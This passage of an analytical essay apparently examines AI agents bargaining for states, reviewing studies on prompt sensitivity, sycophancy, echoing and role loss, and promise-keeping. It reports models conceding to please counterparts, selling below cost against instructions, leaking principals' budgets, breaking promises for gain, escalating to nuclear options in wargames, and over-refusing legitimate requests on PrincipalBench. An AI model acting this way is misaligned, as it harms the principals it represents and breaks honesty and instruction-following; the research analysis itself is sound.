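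Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of a prompt with the same meaning and ran them at a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). The answers differed about as much as answers to a single prompt do at a temperature of 0.2, and less than they do at the usual setting of 1.0. For most models, the differences matched those from sampling at 0.6 or 0.8 only when the researchers also changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role. Those changes make it a different dispute, so they do not test sensitivity to wording alone. The abstract's claim that equivalent rewordings can change the answers more than random sampling does is therefore stronger than the detailed results support.

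Chance also mattered a great deal in a much larger test with newer models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time, so their order may have caused some of this disagreement.

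Adding sentences to a scenario had less effect. Some versions stated that the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the text mentioned a strategic strike, three models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points, and the other five did not change significantly. These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because telling a model that the country's survival is at risk also gives it information about the stakes. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and the models often cited them.

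Translation is a clearer test of wording, because a translated scenario describes the same conflict. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country has nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game without risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. States often sign treaties in two languages, with both texts equally binding, so an agent with this tendency could accept one text and reject the other.

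If these results carry over to bargaining, much of an agent's error would come from chance, and B could learn only part of it by testing copies of the agent. Bad agreements would then be less likely than if B knew the error exactly, and breakdowns more likely. The error would also be easier to reduce, since an operator can lower the temperature or sample many answers and use the most common one. Neither remedy removes an effect of language or wording that is the same in every run.

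### Prompts that restrain a model

Sensitivity to prompts can also be useful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, because simple instructions can restrain the models. They repeated an earlier wargame in which eight countries, all run by the same model, choose each day from 27 possible actions for two weeks. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

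With the standard prompt, the average score was 6.37. Asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57 percent, to 2.76. Asking it to think about balancing its objectives against the risks reduced the score by 28 percent, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by 8 percent. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 reduced the score by 48 percent and narrowed the range of results. Each figure comes from ten runs.

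The reply is fair but incomplete. An instruction to think about de-escalation changes what the principal is asking for, and a model that follows it is behaving as it should. But each of these additions was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can halve escalation when an operator intends it, a few other words might increase it by accident.

Less escalation also doesn't guarantee a better bargain. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In the running example, suppose a restraining prompt lowers the agent's average limit from 0.5 to 0.4, and B knows this. If the error d stays at 0.1, B offers 0.5 and peace is certain, so the prompt has worked. If the prompt also makes the agent steadier, so that d falls to 0.05, B needs to offer only 0.45, and A gets a bad agreement every time. To avoid both conflict and bad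 agreements, a principal needs an agent that is steady around the right limit, which an instruction to be peaceful does not provide.

### When a deadline changes the game

Some prompt changes that look like framing alter the dispute itself. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, nine without a stated deadline and twelve with one. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

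In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne attributes the change to "temporal framing" and warns that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

The warning is sound whatever the cause, but a deadline changes a player's incentives as well as the framing. A side that is losing with ten turns left can wait for its position to improve. If it is still losing on the last turn, it is certain to be defeated unless it escalates, and a reputation for aggression can no longer hurt it. Suppose that holding back would leave it with 0.1 of the prize, while escalating would give it a 0.3 chance of the whole prize but lose it 0.1 either way. Escalating is then worth 0.2 on average, so a rational player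 escalates. The theory therefore predicts a change of conduct near the deadline, and such a change does not show that GPT-5.2 was sensitive to wording.

GPT-5.2's conduct without a deadline is harder to defend. It kept choosing restraint while its position worsened, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. This may be a quirk, or it may be a consistent preference for avoiding nuclear war even if that means losing, which Fearon's model could describe. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while its peak escalation stayed around 850 in both conditions. An agent that doesn't adjust to a deadline may be making the same kind of mistake as the house sellers who got the same price whether their position was strong or weak.

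Payne's design cannot settle the question, as he partly acknowledges. The games with deadlines also differed from the others in their stories and stakes, and each model played only a handful of games in each condition. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, when random accidents in the simulation raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

A better test would make two separate changes to one scenario. The first would add or remove the deadline, which should change how a rational player behaves. The second would only reword the deadline, replacing "the crisis ends after turn 20" with "the crisis lasts 20 turns". If the rewording changed the model's behavior, the model would be prompt-sensitive.

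## Conceding to please the counterpart or one's own user

If A's agent gives ground whenever B objects, B doesn't need to search for a favourable wording. A sycophantic concession is one that an agent makes to agree or please, without gaining anything in return or learning anything new. Suppose A's agent demands 0.6 and B replies only that it is disappointed. This reply doesn't change the odds or costs of war, so a bargainer in Fearon's model would repeat the demand. A's agent can also be sycophantic towards its own government, by endorsing whatever that government already believes about its chances in a war.

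### How a model learns to agree

The usual explanation starts with the people who rate a model's answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The researchers then used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data by 23 features, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

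Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a small bias among raters can grow in training. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts raters' preferences. In the idealised case, training on its predictions multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the predicted reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30 percent of its replies before training, and the average multiplier for endorsements is twice that for corrections. After training, the model endorses the claim in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent, of its replies.

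Training would make the model less sycophantic if corrections had a larger multiplier than agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and found that agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

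Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models. Before preference training, when developers had only shown the models examples of good replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their later scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

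Sycophancy may also cover two habits with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer that someone asserted in the prompt. When the user objected after the model had answered, without naming another answer, these models mostly kept their answer, and every post-trained version gave it up more often. Post-trained models gave up their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. If the user replied "I think the answer is B", they switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up answers they were confident in almost as often as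 answers they were unsure of.

In one test by Yang and colleagues, models without post-training dropped correct answers more often than post-trained models did, which seems to contradict this. But the user in that test went on to give reasons and cite sources. Yielding to a bad argument is credulity, while a bare objection gives the model no reason to change its answer. Much of haggling consists of an objection followed by a different number, which is close to the situation in which the post-trained models switched most often.

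### From the user to the counterpart

Training rewards a model for pleasing users. This habit could carry over to a counterpart, which is not the model's user, because of how programs present the conversation to the model. Chat models learn from transcripts that label each message as coming from the system prompt, the user or the assistant (the model itself), usually with no label for an opponent. The sample code in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) labels every message from the counterpart as "user". The counterpart's complaint then appears where, in training, agreement was often the rewarded response. A program could instead deliver the counterpart's messages as the output of a tool. Comparing the two arrangements would show how much the label matters, but Albayaydh and Zhao did not test this.

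The two habits that Yao and colleagues distinguish may correspond to the two parties an agent can try to please. The counterpart's objection resembles a user's pushback in conversation. The principal's beliefs often appear in the system prompt, like a claim placed before a question. If the parallel holds, conceding to the counterpart comes mainly from post-training, while deferring to the principal's beliefs begins with training on text people wrote and is less peculiar to AI. This is a guess about bargaining, because the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which involve no opponent and no stakes.

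### Concessions in negotiation experiments

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two Llama models, each negotiating with a copy of itself over how to divide 100 units of each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. An even split of both goods is worth 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. When the agents negotiated in free conversation and reached a deal, they achieved 75 percent of the maximum with the smaller model and 76 percent with the larger one. Each figure comes from about 30 negotiations.

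The researchers suggest that the agents settled for what sounded fair, and mention sycophancy as a possible cause of this and of early concessions. They say their experiments do not test the idea. Their main measure, total value, could not show a concession. If the first agent gets m units of the first good and n units of the second, the total value is 300 + m − n, so it is 300 whenever m equals n, whether the agents split everything evenly or one gives up everything.

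*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about harmful concessions. Nine models bargained as buyers and sellers over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the product's estimated wholesale cost and had instructions not to sell below it. The buyer had instructions not to exceed a budget, which ranged from 80 percent of the wholesale cost to 120 percent of the retail price. The table shows the share of all negotiations in which each model broke its limit.

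| Model | As buyer, paid more than its budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

These agreements are bad in the strict sense, because the principal had ruled out the price. They were more common at tight budgets than on average. No buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all the violations come from the three tighter budgets. At the lowest budget, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal, yet Qwen2.5-7B as seller accepted a price below cost in almost 18.5 percent of negotiations.

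Zhu and colleagues blame weak numerical reasoning and failures to follow instructions, not sycophancy. Another of their findings supports this explanation. Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a final one, until the talks ran out of rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, which broke its limits most often, was also especially prone to this. A sycophantic agent would be more likely to accept the seller's price or politely end the talks.

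Another finding looks more like sycophancy. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then quoted a price near that budget, even when that price was above retail, and the buyers accepted without protest. A model trained to answer users' questions might well answer a seller's too, but a model that overlooked the instruction would behave the same way.

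Buyers with generous budgets also settled sooner. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. The rest may arise because buyers make little effort once they can afford the price, which need not have anything to do with pleasing the seller.

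Newer studies also find that agents make concessions for little in return, but they don't establish why. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew their counterpart's preferences understood them accurately but often conceded without getting much back. Such an agent might be trying to please, or it might know what the other side wants without knowing how to use the information. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model often conceded too much after meeting resistance, and that training it on negotiation made its concessions more selective. That training could have taught the model strategy or removed a habit of agreeing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off, as one would expect if the problem were weak strategy. Not all models concede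 too easily. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was even more rigid than people when acting as the seller.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To identify sycophancy, an experiment has to rule out poor strategy and a preference for even splits as reasons for conceding. Suppose A's agent knows that war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so an even division of the surplus would give A 0.6. The agent then learns nothing new from B's complaints. In half of the negotiations, B rejects each demand with a neutral "no". In the other half, B makes the same offers but says it is disappointed. A sycophantic agent will concede more to the disappointed B. Neither of the other explanations gives an agent a reason to do so.

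A second comparison would vary which side the offer favors. An agent that values fairness should refuse a share of 0.52 for A and hold out for something near 0.6, however unhappy B sounds. If B offered A 0.68, the same agent might propose a lower share for A without being asked. A sycophantic agent would accept less than 0.6 if B complained, and would have no reason to give back any of A's share if B seemed content.

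Researchers could check whether a concession came from weak strategy by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asking what A should do. If this copy advises A to stand firm where the negotiating copy gave in, lack of understanding is unlikely to explain the concession. If both copies make the same mistake, the model probably doesn't know how to bargain.

Yang and colleagues also found, in each of the three model families they studied, a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less sycophantic. If sycophancy causes the concessions, weakening this pattern during a negotiation should reduce them. But in *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three suspected modes of sycophancy and found that a classifier could identify the mode from the text only 57.8 percent of the time, while the model's internal activity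 separated the modes perfectly. A pattern found with questions about political opinions might therefore have little effect on concessions in a negotiation.

### What a soft agent does to the dispute

The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative. War is again worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but A's agent will accept 0.42 if B presses hard enough, so negotiations are less likely to break down.

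If B knows about the weakness, it will offer 0.42 instead of 0.5. Qian and colleagues warn that agents which concede too readily "invite exploitation". Agents that are not soft can be affected too. Suppose B makes one final offer and knows that 80 percent of agents accept 0.42, while the rest refuse anything below 0.5. An offer of 0.42 brings B an average of 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.524, compared with 0.5 from the safe offer. B therefore offers 0.42, and one dispute in five ends in war. The lower offer is better for B whenever more than about 71 percent of agents are soft. Bargaining would never break down if every agent were firm, because B would offer 0.5, or if every agent were soft, though every deal would then be bad for A.

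A bad agreement may not last, either. A's government gets 0.42 under the treaty and would get 0.5 from war, so it gains by repudiating the treaty unless it would lose more than 0.08 in penalties or reputation. Repudiation need not lead to war, because both sides would prefer a new deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. But B saw A's agent accept 0.42 and may think the government is bluffing. If B insists on the old terms, it keeps 0.58 if A is bluffing and gets 0.3 from war if A is not. B does better by insisting than by giving A 0.5 if it is more than about 71 percent sure of a bluff. A's agent created this risk of war by accepting 0.42, which misled B about A's reservation value.

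### Pleasing one's own side

An agent that is sycophantic towards its principal can confirm the principal's mistaken estimate of who would win a war. Suppose A's true chance of victory is 0.6, but A's government believes it is 0.75 and B's government believes it is 0.45. Each government asks its own agent for an assessment, and each agent endorses its government's belief. If war would cost each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.65 of the disputed good and B concedes at most 0.55, so no division is acceptable to both. Honest assessments would have allowed any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7.

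In general, the range disappears when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war. Those costs are 0.2 here, so it is enough for each side to be too optimistic by slightly more than 0.1. The agents can follow their instructions perfectly while negotiating and still fail to find a deal, because they made the mistake when they advised their governments.

The studies of sycophancy described above make parts of this double optimism plausible, but they do not demonstrate it, because none of them placed two advised governments in a dispute. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can favour agreement with users who hold opposite views on the same question, because raters reward agreement with whoever is asking. One benchmark used by Yang and colleagues includes pairs of posts that describe the same personal conflict from each side, and counts a model as sycophantic if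 it absolves both people. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which conversations with sycophantic models made people more overconfident and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

The example also depends on the governments being optimistic to begin with and trusting their agents' advice. If A's government instead put A's chance at 0.45 and B's government put it at 0.75, sycophantic agents would leave a range from 0.35 to 0.85, wider than the true one. If A's government knows that its agent agrees with everything, it learns nothing from the agent's endorsement and should not change its mind. A government that wants a useful estimate could ask for one without first revealing its own.

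Trying to please its own user could also make an agent tougher in a negotiation. This may be why Pan and colleagues saw more bluffing about fixed limits when an active user was involved, though they did not establish the reason.

### When agreeable agents favour peace

Agreeableness may be desirable in agents if the aim is to avoid war, and there is some evidence for this view. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents instructed to be agreeable had given up more than 40 percent of their initial demand in a refund dispute by the final turns, while disagreeable agents mostly stayed below 10 percent. The agreeable agents also reached a resolution more often. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reports that Kirshner and colleagues found language-model agents more inclined towards agreement than people, which made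 the results more efficient but less equal. Warm agents also did well in a large negotiation competition run at MIT, though an agent can be warm without conceding anything.

The objection is right if the agent's concessions stop at its principal's reservation value, because A then has no reason to repudiate the deal, however poor. Even a deal at 0.42 preserves peace if A cannot get out of it without significant loss. That may be better for everyone except A than a war that destroys 0.2, though A might stop using such an agent.

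Agents that concede too readily do not correct their governments' overoptimism about war. Take the case in which A's government puts A's chance of winning at 0.75 and B's government puts it at 0.45, and suppose each agent will concede 0.08 beyond its government's limit. A's agent will now accept 0.57 and B's agent will concede up to 0.63, so the two can sign a treaty that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would really get from war. But A's government believes it could get 0.65 by fighting, and B's government believes it could get 0.45. Both therefore regard the treaty as worse than war, and each has a reason to repudiate it.

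## Losing the assigned role in a long negotiation

Some agents stop acting for their principal altogether. This differs from accepting 0.42 to please B, where the agent is still acting for A, however badly. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that booked a hotel room for a customer. After the hotel confirmed a price of $140, the customer's agent replied, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

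Persona instability is an agent's drift away from its assigned role or goal during a conversation. In one form, called echoing, the agent takes on its counterpart's role. An agent that changes its mind for a good reason has not lost its role. If B proves that its army is larger than A thought, A's agent should lower its demand, and it is still acting for A when it does. An agent that breaks its word for gain hasn't lost its role either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest in simple games. Such a model is pursuing a goal, whereas the customer's agent had nothing to gain by speaking for the hotel.

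### Buyers that talk like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues, at Salesforce, had pairs of agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. They also included a medical consultation between a doctor and a patient, which involves no sale. They tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, against three versions of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had private instructions and a private scoring rule. The hotel customer's agent, for example, gained a point for every dollar below its $150 budget and lost one for every dollar above it.

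The average rate of echoing across the trading domains ranged from 5 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Some models' rates also varied widely between domains.

| Customer's model | Trading conversations with echoing | Average turn at which echoing began |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on domain | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on domain | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average | – |
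| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on domain | 3–4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on domain | 3–4 |

Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8 percent of conversations, compared with 37.7 percent without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In one conversation, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was trying to buy battery cells from a supplier that had none in its catalogue. It offered to sell the supplier 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

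In all three trading domains, customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents did. But a difference between buyers and sellers isn't always a sign of a lost role. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 newer models and found that as sellers, all of them reached slightly fewer deals than they did as buyers but gained more from those deals, with no sign that they had confused the two roles.

Echoing rarely prevented a sale, since 93 percent of all conversations ended with a completed task. But Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those conversations, so their study cannot show whether it also causes breakdowns. They also do not compare the prices that echoing and non-echoing buyers paid. The hotel customer's agent began to echo only after it had agreed a price, so the echoing cost its principal nothing. In a car sale, the seller asked $36,000 for a car with a backup camera. The buyer's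 agent, talking like a salesman, "offered" the same car for $35,000, and the seller accepted. So although the study is good evidence that agents lose their roles, it is weak evidence that this leads them to make bad agreements.

### How the researchers recognised echoing

GPT-4o used a description of the two roles to judge whether any message in each conversation suited the counterpart's role better than the speaker's. People also reviewed 150 conversations, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 91.1 percent of the time.

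On one sample of conversations, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28 percent, while three other models acting as judges flagged it in 38 to 46 percent. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their published rates may be too low. The human review doesn't support this, because reviewers rejected 13 percent of the cases GPT-4o flagged, and GPT-4o missed only 5 percent of the cases reviewers found.

Some of the flagged messages are also ambiguous. In another hotel conversation, the customer's agent wrote "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether to finalise the booking. The researchers classify this as hotel language. But the customer's agents had a tool for saving offers, and an assistant might write the same thing to the person it was booking for. The agent may have mistaken the hotel for its customer rather than taken on the hotel's role.

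### Mirroring the counterpart or reverting to an assistant

Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that post-training is a cause. It mostly teaches models to serve a human customer, so a model playing the customer is in an unfamiliar position. This would explain why buyers echo more than sellers. They also take the Llama models' low echoing rates as a sign that training matters more than size.

The Llama results only weakly support this view. Developers trained those models to be assistants too, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest echoing rate of any model in the medical consultations, at 30 percent. GPT-5 is also an assistant and rarely echoed in any domain. If post-training is responsible, the cause must be something that differs between companies' methods or between releases. The experiment can't identify it, because the models also differ in size and earlier training. The researchers did not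 compare any model before and after post-training or examine the models' internal activity.

There is better evidence that models have a trained default they can return to. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault made the program send Paul's description only on the first turn and only the conversation history after that. The agent then failed in some way in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by referring to Paul as someone else. When the program sent the description every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Nearly all agents without the description identified themselves as Claude when asked who they were. The description was missing because of a software fault rather than the model's training, but training determined what the agent became without it.

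In a sale, it is hard to tell whether an agent is mirroring the seller or reverting to its default, because sellers and assistants sound alike. A dispute between two states, A and B, would distinguish the two. If A's agent mirrored B, it would argue for the smallest possible share for A, whereas if it reverted to a helpful assistant, it might act as a neutral adviser and propose 0.6, a good deal for A.

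Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models while the models played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, made the activity less like the assistant's. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to this default character. A buyer that begins to offer services would be moving in the opposite direction, towards the assistant. Nobody appears to have measured this during a negotiation. If reversion to the assistant explains echoing, a buyer's activity should become more like the assistant's before the buyer first talks like the seller.

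Part of the problem may be how programs record a conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between clients seeking advice and agents responding to them, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. When the program used a conventional record, people found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pairing. When it rewrote the record for each agent, marking every message as the agent's own or its partner's, they found none. A language-model judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent of the conversations with the rewritten record, which is a reason for caution about rates from such judges.

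Nobody appears to have repeated the trading experiment on models released in 2026. Luo and Laban's experiment is the closest thing to a replication on newer models, but it did not involve bargaining. A badly kept record is unlikely to explain all the echoing at Salesforce, because the code that Shekkizhar and colleagues print already labels an agent's own messages "assistant". The counterpart's messages were probably labelled "user", as in Albayaydh and Zhao's code. One Gemini customer agent planned in its private reasoning to report details "back to the user to keep things flowing".

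The choice of counterpart matters too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral in either role, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept its strong stance. GPT-4.1 nano's style of argument moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual style, while Claude Haiku 4.5's moved about a quarter of the way. These debates can't show whether a model that softened had lost its role or been persuaded by a good argument.

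### Keeping an agent in its role

Explicit instructions had a limited effect. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three prompts. The strictest told the hotel customer's agent to represent only the customer's interests and not to worry about the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations whichever prompt it had, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

Making the agent state its role in every reply worked better. The program required each reply to contain two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message, and passed only the message to the counterpart. With this format, echoing fell to about 9 percent. That figure covers only GPT and Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine the format with their tools. It therefore leaves out the model that echoed most, so comparing it with the overall average of about a third would exaggerate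 the improvement.

The stricter format may have helped more than the statement of the role did. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a similar remedy in long coding sessions, combining a reminder of the model's identity with an example of the required format. On new tasks, this improved compliance with format instructions by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure and no reminder worked just as well. The Salesforce researchers did not test a placebo.

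A badly placed reminder can make things worse. In another attempt, the program added the agent's role description to the agent's own last message every few turns. An agent representing a customer, which was already talking like the hotel, copied the reminder into its next message to the hotel and did not return to its role.

### Disloyalty without a lost role

An agent can remember whom it represents and still serve them badly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which tests for this by having an agent communicate separately with its principal and a counterpart. In one example, a woman selling a used car will accept no less than $12,000 and tells her agent to keep this secret. The agent fails if it reveals the figure, gives in when the buyer threatens to leave, or hints that she is keen to sell. It also fails if it refuses a legitimate request from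 the seller, such as summarising her notes, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

On PrincipalBench, nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20 percent of runs. GPT-5 failed in 71 percent, almost always by refusing legitimate requests, although it was among the models least prone to echoing. An agent can therefore keep its role and still be a poor representative. Llama-3.1-70B did fairly well on both tests, with a 19 percent failure rate on PrincipalBench.

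These two kinds of failure would affect a negotiation differently. If A's agent reveals that A would accept 0.5, B can offer exactly that, which is a poor result for A but still a deal A would accept. An agent that refuses too much may lose the deal. Newer models still leak such information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget.

Li and Shi attribute disloyal concessions to a trained habit of deferring to the current speaker, which also produces sycophancy, but they did not test this explanation. They also wrote a prompt with seven loyalty rules, which cut one Qwen model's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent but did not help the models that refused too much. The prompt also made some agents treat their own principal as the adversary. In 9 of 12 trials designed to provoke this mistake, the agent refused the principal's request. Adding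 a label identifying who the agent was talking to reduced this to 3 of 12. No method they tried produced a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused legitimate requests.

### Drift and the length of the talks

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 5 percent chance of losing its role at each turn and never recovers it. The chance that it has lost its role after n turns is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46 percent after 12 turns and 87 percent after 40. If both sides use such agents, the chance that at least one has lost its role after 12 turns each is 71 percent.

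This would give the side with the steadier agent a reason to stall. Suppose A's agent demands 0.6 but would accept 0.42 once it had drifted, while B's agent never drifts. If B accepts A's demand at once, it keeps 0.4. If it stalls for 12 turns, it has a 46 percent chance of keeping 0.58 and otherwise keeps 0.4, for an average of about 0.48. B therefore gains by stalling as long as the delay itself reduces its payoff by less than 0.08.

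In practice, the risk of drift varies from turn to turn. In the Salesforce experiment, echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations averaging 9.6 turns. A constant 5 percent chance per turn would put the average onset near turn 5 in conversations of that length. Either the risk rises as a conversation goes on, or something near the end triggers echoing. The second explanation is plausible because confirming a booking, which is normally the seller's job, comes last. In that case, a 40-turn negotiation might carry no more risk than a 10-turn one.

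Evidence from other settings also suggests that the risk is not constant. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports that agents talking with older adults rarely strayed from their assigned task at the start of a session. In most types of session, they strayed most often in the later middle. Their lapses lasted about two turns on average, so the agents usually recovered. Fraile Navarro found that Paul was as likely to fail after one automated status check as after fifteen.

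### Promises that outlast the agent's role

An agent that drifts from its assigned role can break a promise that is still worth keeping. This differs from the classic commitment problem, in which a state breaks its promise because a shift in power has made breaking it profitable. Suppose A's agent promises B that A will not fortify a border town, and the promise remains in A's interest. Months later, one of A's generals asks the agent to help plan a fort. If the agent has reverted to a general-purpose assistant, it may help. The promise fails because the agent no longer pursues the goal it had when it made the promise, and both A and B are worse off.

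Drift could undo a promise even if power never shifted, though how often would depend on the model and the software around it. Among 18 of Fraile Navarro's agents that had resumed normal conversation after failing, only one still identified itself as Paul. B may not be able to tell drift from a calculated breach, and if it mistakes drift for a breach, it may decide that no agreement with A is safe.

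Penalties deter calculated breaches. If A would gain 0.2 by breaking a promise, a bond of 0.3 that A would forfeit to B gives A a reason to keep its word. The bond does not deter an agent that has stopped weighing A's gains and losses, though it still compensates B. A reputation for honesty likewise deters only an agent that still cares about A's future.

Remedies for drift don't solve the classic problem of deliberate breach. A can make its agent restate its role in every message, or have a program check each action against a list of A's promises. This should reassure B that A won't break a promise by accident. But A controls the program and can change it as soon as A would gain from breaking a promise. To protect B against both accidental and deliberate breaches, a guarantee has to take the decision away from A and its agent, for instance by having a neutral state occupy the border town.

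Replacing the agent before each round of talks could also limit drift, but only if the new agent doesn't inherit it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that, in a simulated trading firm, recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure but often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A new agent should therefore start from the treaty rather than the old transcript.

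An agent with a list of its promises also needs a rule about who may cancel them. In the simulated workplace of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone to whom they had promised nothing. A rule about who could release the agent, combined with the agent's own record of its promises, corrected this. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes breaking a feasible promise from making one that the agent never had the means to keep. For example, A's agent might promise to warn B before any troop movement, even though it has no memory between sessions. Neither a bond nor a reminder of its role would enable it to keep that promise, so B would have to check what the agent can do.

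## Exploitation by persuasive or deceptive opponents

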